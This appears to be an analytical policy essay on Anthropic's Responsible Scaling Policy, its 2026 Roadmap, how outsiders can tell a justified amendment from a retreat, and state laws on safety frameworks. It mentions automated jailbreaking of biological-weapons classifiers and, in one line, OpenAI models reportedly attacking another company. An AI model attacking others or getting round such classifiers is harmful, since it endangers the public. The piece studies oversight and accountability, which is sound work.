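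Her model doesn't deal with preparation either. Nobody in it can make the shocks less likely, whereas a company can make a shortfall less likely by starting work early. Her result is therefore a reason to look for a middle way between a rigid rule and full discretion, but whether such a rule gets safeguards built depends on what companies do.

### What the ASL-3 deadline produced

Anthropic's main example of a safeguard that its policy produced is its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' questions and Claude's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Karnofsky believes the company's systems would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks on dangerous subjects without something much like the policy. He says researchers prioritized the work largely because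 of pressure from the policy.

Karnofsky gives even more credit to the way the policy coordinated the company. A classifier protects people only after engineers have built it into the products and made it cheap and fast enough to run there, and they have to adapt it whenever the products change. Other staff deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocks, decide who deserves an exemption, and make sure that partners who offer Claude on their own platforms run the same checks. These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, some teams would have made the effort and others wouldn't, which would have left the defences weak because they depend on many things going right at once.

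This is plausible, because classifiers annoy paying customers and use computing power, so a company has less commercial reason to build them than to protect its weights from theft. But Anthropic reports that some of its competitors have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have followed Anthropic's example, as it hoped, or they may have acted without needing such a requirement. The blogger thezvi, a critic of the 2026 rewrite, grants that the old policy strengthened safeguards, but only modestly. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether this one goal deserved all the energy it received.

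The policy kept some of its effect after the deadline passed. Anthropic had published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard, and when someone later proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Anthropic has since made this a general rule. If it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report any noteworthy departure, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. In terms of the model, this slightly discourages every weakening, including those too minor to prompt a policy amendment.

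Even so, a large gap went unnoticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models without the biological classifiers, on platforms for collecting human feedback (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The gap lasted eleven months and was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). At least five of those months must therefore have fallen while version 2.2, which included the threat of a pause, was in force.

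Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and it now thinks there are more likely to be similar problems it doesn't know about. In February it had not thought of the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and no penalty for falling short can motivate people to close a gap they haven't noticed.

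The effect on security is harder to judge. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, including an in-house security team, a council of executives to oversee security, and decoy copies of model weights to expose intruders. By the end of March 2025 it had set up both the team and the council, the company confirmed in NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Work was therefore under way well before Anthropic activated the standard in May, as one would hope from a forcing function. But investors had just valued the company at $61.5 billion, and a company worth that much needs a serious security team even without a safety policy.

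Karnofsky credits the policy with faster growth in security capacity, which he considers clearly good. He has mixed feelings about the emphasis on model weights and on limiting outgoing data, and takes some responsibility for the focus on weights.

If he is right that Anthropic could have met the weaker reading of ASL-3 security without those limits, the company built an expensive control that its amended standard may not have needed, possibly because some staff were still working toward the stricter reading. If so, the stricter requirement had already had much of its effect before Anthropic relaxed it, and engineers who start with the relaxed version might build less.

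Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from Karnofsky, who worked on the policy himself. He also criticised the old policy's effects on security, which makes his praise for its effect on jailbreaks more believable. But he and Anthropic cite that success as a reason to expect good results from the Roadmap, which gives them an interest in claiming it. Nobody has a comparison case, such as a similar company that faced the same risks with no requirement or with one it could not amend. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that stopping work speeds up safeguards, but the pauses came after its models had attacked another company.

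### Why ASL-4 preparation lacked urgency

Karnofsky blames the lack of urgency in preparing for ASL-4 on an unreachable target, the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

The same thing would happen, though, if staff expected the company to change the rule. Karnofsky was already pushing for a less binding policy three months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections. Employees who knew this had less reason to spend years building for ASL-4. In the model, A would have been low for them, and even a feasible target would not have motivated them much.

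Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 standards either. Engineers may have lacked urgency simply because nobody could tell them what to build.

These explanations call for different remedies. A company whose target is impossible should choose an easier one. A company whose staff expect an amendment should make amendments harder to pass, and a company with an unwritten standard should write it. All three conditions held at Anthropic, so we can't tell from its experience with ASL-4 which mattered most. That experience does weaken any claim that the threat of a pause is enough to produce safeguards, since the policy still contained that threat.

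### The Frontier Safety Roadmap since February 2026

The Roadmap is meant to get safeguards built without threatening a delay. Anthropic's staff have debated whether it can be as powerful as the old commitments, and Karnofsky calls this an open question. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly backed a safety goal, and he does not think it ever made people sacrifice everything else to that goal. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to supply much of the same pressure under the Roadmap. Thezvi complains that Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals and not as commitments, and suspects that Anthropic keeps them out of the policy because it updates them so often.

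Anthropic began with eight goals. The company itself reported the outcomes below, which cover the period up to late November, in its current Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) and in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had started two. |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
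| Propose policies to governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an update of 8 July |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour follow its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic reworded the goal in July and retired it on 19 October with some of the work undone. |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug-hunters can | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
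| Keep central records of AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make many smaller security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open. Anthropic added data-centre and platform security in October. |

The three goals that are still open have the same dates as when Anthropic (2026) presented the Roadmap in May, and Anthropic has not recorded any of the eight goals as missed. But the goals differ greatly in difficulty. Two of the four that Anthropic met required only writing a report or choosing some projects, and it had said it was "highly confident" of meeting both.

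The jailbreak goal was a real test, since Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet it. The company built an automated system and compared it with people who had tried to get past its biological-weapons classifiers for a reward. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the reward programme had taken weeks or months. Beating the best entry on each question doesn't show that the system finds as wide a variety of jailbreaks as hundreds of people do, and Anthropic judged the result itself. Still, Anthropic set the goal partly to stay ahead of state-backed attackers, so a modest public goal produced something useful for a problem on which ASL-4 preparation had stalled.

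One of the two security projects, which is also relevant to ASL-4, explored how Anthropic's main work would function under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. When Anthropic postponed the first phase in May, it already doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It still built prototypes to measure how much these networks would slow people down. In October it announced that it would soon use isolated environments to run some of its systems for answering users. Having a goal with a date may have kept Anthropic working on the idea, although the attack on Hugging Face in July could have done as much to change its mind. Anthropic recorded the project as completed even though it had put little work into the physical security controls that the goal included.

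The other project produced a working prototype on time. The prototype verifies that an answer comes from a particular set of weights and not a tampered copy. Anthropic's original list of candidates also included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a trial in which employees could use its models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. Both would have addressed the insiders it excluded from its security standard in 2025. Anthropic chose neither, though it hopes to detect worrying behaviour by insiders once it has central records to search.

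The Roadmap was least successful on alignment. Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic had promised to publish any changes within 90 days of making them internally. In July it reworded the promise so that the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. It also planned to check a sample of its training data against the Constitution, and to test its own arguments about alignment thoroughly, for example by applying its methods to models it had deliberately made misaligned.

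In October Anthropic reported that the data check had found nothing its existing reviews had missed, so it no longer runs the check routinely. If the check adds nothing, dropping it is a good example of the flexibility Karnofsky wants, because under a rigid rule staff would have had to keep running it. But a check can also find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough, and Anthropic's update does not mention testing the check on planted problems. The company also wrote that it had tested its alignment arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended", and gave no reason. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date and has not yet set another dated goal for alignment. It will have to discuss the matter in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

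Other goals were easy to meet or abandon. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the data retention goal that it would set new goals based on the report, but the details allowed it to announce that it would not, which it did in May. It explained that it was already working on a major data retention project and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may well be true, but if the company can carry out a major safety project without a public deadline, it is harder to know how much the public deadlines contribute. One of the policy goals it added in October also allows it to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one, by 15 January 2027.

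Some goals may also come due too late. Anthropic thinks its models might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to meet most of its goals by then, but the many smaller security improvements aren't due until July.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model to improve its safeguards, returning to a method closer to the old policy's. Mathur reported that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security projects, and that the company then moved more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

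According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The people doing this work have the incentive that a fixed rule is supposed to create, because the model will be delayed further if they are late. The length of that delay depends on what Anthropic's leaders consider satisfactory.

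## Whether outsiders can tell a correction from a retreat

A company can rewrite a safety requirement because the requirement was wrong or because the company was about to miss it. People inside the company may know which reason mattered more, but outsiders have to infer it from what the company publishes, and the new text may look the same either way.

### What the date of a change shows

Suppose a developer loosens a requirement, and an outsider thinks it equally likely that the developer was failing to meet it or honestly correcting a mistake. She then learns that the change came in the last eight days before a release. Her conclusion should depend on how often each kind of change comes that late. The figures below are illustrative.

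If developers made 200 changes, 100 because of shortfalls and 100 as honest corrections, and 30% of the shortfall-driven changes and 2% of the honest corrections fell in the last eight days, shortfalls would have driven 30 of the 32 late changes. A late change would therefore be about 94% likely to have been driven by a shortfall.

The 2% may be much too low, because preparing for a release also exposes errors. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required staff to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company met the standard. The person who drafted that report for Claude Opus 4 may have been the first in months to ask what "most insider risk" meant. If 15% of honest corrections come in the last eight days, there are 45 late changes, and the chance of a shortfall falls to 30 in 45, or about 67%.

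The result also depends on how likely the observer thought a shortfall was at the start. Someone who initially gives it only a 20% chance ends at 79% with the first set of figures and 33% with the second.

An honest correction can also come just before a release by coincidence. Eight days are about 2% of a year, so the lower figure is roughly what chance alone would produce for a developer with one release a year. If the developer releases a model every two months, about 13% of randomly timed corrections would fall in the eight days before a release. The lower figure fits the insider amendment better if we count only releases that bring a new standard into force, since those are rare.

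Critics also tend to notice the changes that look bad. Anthropic amended its policy seven times between the first version and the end of May 2026. If each amendment had a 13% chance of falling within the eight-day window by coincidence, the chance that at least one would is about 62%. The window's length comes from the insider case. With a two-week window, critics could also have counted the May 2026 rewording of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

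A late change is therefore a good reason to ask a company questions, but it doesn't answer them.

### Six tests of a change

Outsiders can learn more from what a company does around the change. The most useful signs are those a retreating company would find hard to imitate.

Advance notice is one sign that a change is a correction rather than a retreat. A company that publishes a looser requirement months before needing it gives critics time to object, and it probably knows less at that point about whether it will fall short.

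The stated reason for a change is easier to fake. A correction should come with a reason that would hold even if the safeguards were ready, such as evidence that a threat is less serious than the company had thought. But a company in retreat can usually find such a reason, and requiring one penalizes companies that admit they ran out of time. Readers therefore have to check whether the reason justifies the whole change.

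The most informative test is whether the company discloses if it had met the old requirement. A company making an honest correction can do this easily, while one that fell short has to confess, lie or stay silent. Anthropic made such a disclosure when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, though the lapses it admitted were minor, and a company has better reasons to be discreet about security. But disclosing whether it had met the March 2025 wording on insiders would have told a thief little, because it was already clear from the new footnote whom the standard no longer covered.

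A company can also add a protection to compensate for the one it removes, or let someone independent review the change. Outsiders can then check whether the company tightens its requirements as well as loosening them. If it only ever finds that they were too strict, it is probably not just correcting random errors. This test is informative only after several changes, and a company can easily pass it by tightening rules in ways that place no extra burden on it.

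The table applies these tests to three of Anthropic's changes.

| Test | Insider exclusion, May 2025 | Promise to define ASL-4, withdrawn March 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Eight days before the release | Seven weeks before the release, in a changelog | None for the public, though many staff saw drafts |
| A reason that does not depend on readiness | Yes, though Karnofsky later added feasibility | Yes, but it did not justify dropping the deadline | Only in part. Anthropic said it could not meet the higher standards alone. |
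| Disclosure of whether it had met the old requirement | No | Not in the changelog. It later pointed to its thresholds and tests. | Partly. It had published its latest threshold decision two weeks earlier. |
| Compensating protection | None | A promise to reconsider all thresholds | Mainly transparency, through the Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| Independent review of the change | None published | None published | None published |
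| Changes in both directions | No. It was the only change in that version. | Yes. The same version tightened other requirements. | Yes, but the largest changes loosened requirements. |

The insider exclusion does worst, and the missing disclosure counts against it more than the date does. Suppose that 60% of companies making an honest correction would say they had met the old requirement, but only 10% of those with a shortfall would say so. Silence is then 2.25 times as likely after a shortfall (90% against 40%), which raises the probability of a shortfall from the 67% calculated earlier to about 82%. This assumes that silence and late timing are independent signs, which they may not be, since a company in a hurry is more likely to leave things out. The public evidence makes it reasonable to suspect a shortfall but does not prove one.

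The withdrawn ASL-4 promise is a mixed case. Anthropic acted earlier, gave a reason and tightened other rules in the same version, but a reader who relied on its website would not have learned that it had dropped the promise.

Version 3.0 is easier to classify. Anthropic openly gave up commitments that it thought it could not meet alone, so outsiders know that it retreated from them. They still disagree about whether it was right to do so, and these tests cannot settle that question.

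### What the law requires when a framework changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gave these frameworks legal force. Companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

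California's act does not forbid a company from weakening its framework, specify what a justification must contain, or require advance notice. A developer could loosen a requirement, release a model eight days later, and publish the change 22 days after that. Anthropic's own rule in 2025 was stricter because it required the company to publish changes before they took effect. A California developer must still publish a report by the time it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and an attentive reader might notice the change there.

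The act may encourage companies to amend their frameworks. A company that breaks its framework risks a penalty, while one that amends it first only has to publish and explain the change. The effect is probably small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

Two other provisions make a retreat easier to expose. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A claim to have met the old requirement is therefore more believable than it would have been in May 2025, before the act existed. The act also protects employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. If a company broke its framework in April and amended the text in May, an employee who knew of the violation could still report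 it.

It is less clear how far this applies to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If only that document counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the act would not require the company to publish a justification for amending the RSP.

New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state also gave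 a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Depending on how far that power reaches, the office might be able to regulate amendments to frameworks more closely.

Illinois goes furthest in letting outsiders check a company's claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 30-day rule as California's law and the same maximum penalties as New York's. Its framework rules apply from 1 January 2028. A company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

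The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explains any material deviations. The company must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

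The auditor checks, among other duties, whether the company followed its own framework. The act does not specify which version to use if the company changed its framework during the year. The most natural reading is that each version applies to the months it was in force, so an amendment in May would not hide a breach in April. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the amendment was justified.

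California's legislature also considered a requirement for audits starting in 2030 but dropped it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In Illinois, lawmakers debated whether there were enough qualified auditors. State legislator Didech argued that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Illinois lawmakers also postponed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028.

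The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum that a company cannot remove by amending its own framework. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the largest risks from their models acceptable. They also commit to updating the framework and notifying the EU's AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary. METR (2025) has drafted a template based on the Code, with a changelog and a section on what should trigger a reassessment of the framework.

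A company that weakened its framework until it was no longer state of the art could fall short of the Code even if it announced the change properly. But "state of the art" is open to interpretation, and if several leading companies weaken their frameworks together, the standard may fall too. The Code is also voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

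Most of these rules therefore help expose the weakening of a requirement but do not prevent it. Under California's act, the public may learn of the change only after the model is in use.

### Notice periods and freezes

A developer could promise to give notice before a looser requirement takes effect. If Anthropic had been bound by a 60-day notice period in May 2025, the insider amendment would have taken effect on 13 July, 52 days after it released Opus 4. Until then, Anthropic would have had to meet the old wording, use interim measures that gave the same assurance, or postpone the release.

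The remedy has a drawback if the old wording really was a mistake. During those 52 days, researchers might have had to work under burdensome controls, or customers might have waited for the model, with little gain in safety. A company can limit this problem by letting stricter requirements take effect at once and delaying only looser ones. However, it isn't always obvious whether a change makes a requirement stricter or looser. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in 2026, it made some parts harder to cross and another part easier.

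A notice period would also make timing less useful as evidence of a retreat, because companies would learn to amend their policies 61 days before a release instead of eight. It would still be an improvement, because two months before a release a company knows less about whether it will fall short and has to think more about whether the requirement makes sense.

A stricter rule would freeze the text once the company begins testing a model, so that it can't see the results and then change what follows from them. A general freeze could be unworkable, though, because the tests of different models overlap. If a company starts testing a new model every two months and each takes three months to reach release, some model is always in testing and the company can never amend the text.

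The company could instead apply the version in force when it began testing each model and use the new version only for later models. Opus 4 would then probably have had to meet the March wording, since Anthropic expected a full assessment to take about a month and released the model eight days after the amendment. But staff would have to apply two versions of the policy at once, and they might have to add expensive safeguards to a harmless model because of a badly designed test. The company could also avoid the older version by delaying the official start of testing, unless the policy defined when testing begins.

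### Outside approval and embedded evaluators

An outside body with the power to approve weaker requirements could let genuine corrections through quickly and block the rest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the obvious candidate. In 2026 it gained the power to approve certain Risk Reports and request outside reviews of them, and Anthropic must now brief it regularly.

None of this lets the Trust block an amendment. It could ask reviewers to examine a Risk Report that discusses a weakened safeguard, but by then the weaker requirement might already be in force. A veto over looser requirements would let the Trust stop them before they take effect.

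With a veto, the Trust might block a good correction because it doesn't understand the technical reasons, or approve a bad one because it relies on the company's explanation. It would need expert advice from people who don't report to Anthropic's management. It would also need time to deliberate, and meanwhile the company would have to keep following a rule it had just found unworkable.

Anthropic has argued that wider outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them, which would signal demand. Illinois has in effect taken this approach by requiring audits and giving the market until 2028 to supply auditors.

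In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic's agreement with METR had produced one public result, an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

Reviewing amendments requires different information from measuring how fast models improve. To tell a correction from a retreat, evaluators would need to see when the company concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, what state its safeguards were in that day, and when someone first proposed the change. They would also need permission to publish their conclusion even if the company disliked it. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that can amend its policy may also be able to narrow or end the evaluators' access. Evaluators may therefore hesitate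 to criticise it.

Outside evaluation also burdens the company. Evaluators take up the time of staff trying to finish the safeguards, and each additional person with access to sensitive systems is another potential insider threat.

### Audits against the old text

Auditing the company against the version of a requirement it has just replaced is the remedy that interferes least with real corrections. The company can still amend a requirement whenever it likes, but an independent auditor then checks whether the company met the old version up to the day of the change and publishes the result.

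This would still let a company weaken a requirement, but the company could no longer avoid a finding of noncompliance by changing the text in time, as Northgate's board did when it amended its framework before the release. A company confident that it had met the old requirement would risk little, while one that had missed it would have to defend both the shortfall and the new wording.

Auditors cost money and would need access to sensitive security records. The Illinois act addresses the security risk by letting a company require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies. Vague requirements are a harder problem. An auditor asked whether Anthropic's controls mitigated "most insider risk" might reasonably conclude that the wording was too unclear to judge. That finding would still be useful, because it would support Anthropic's claim that the footnote needed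 correcting.

The audit would be more informative if developers also published the date when they first could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra. For Opus 4, the auditor would need to establish that date and then examine Anthropic's insider controls from that day until 14 May 2025. Anthropic could still commission this audit if it has kept its records.
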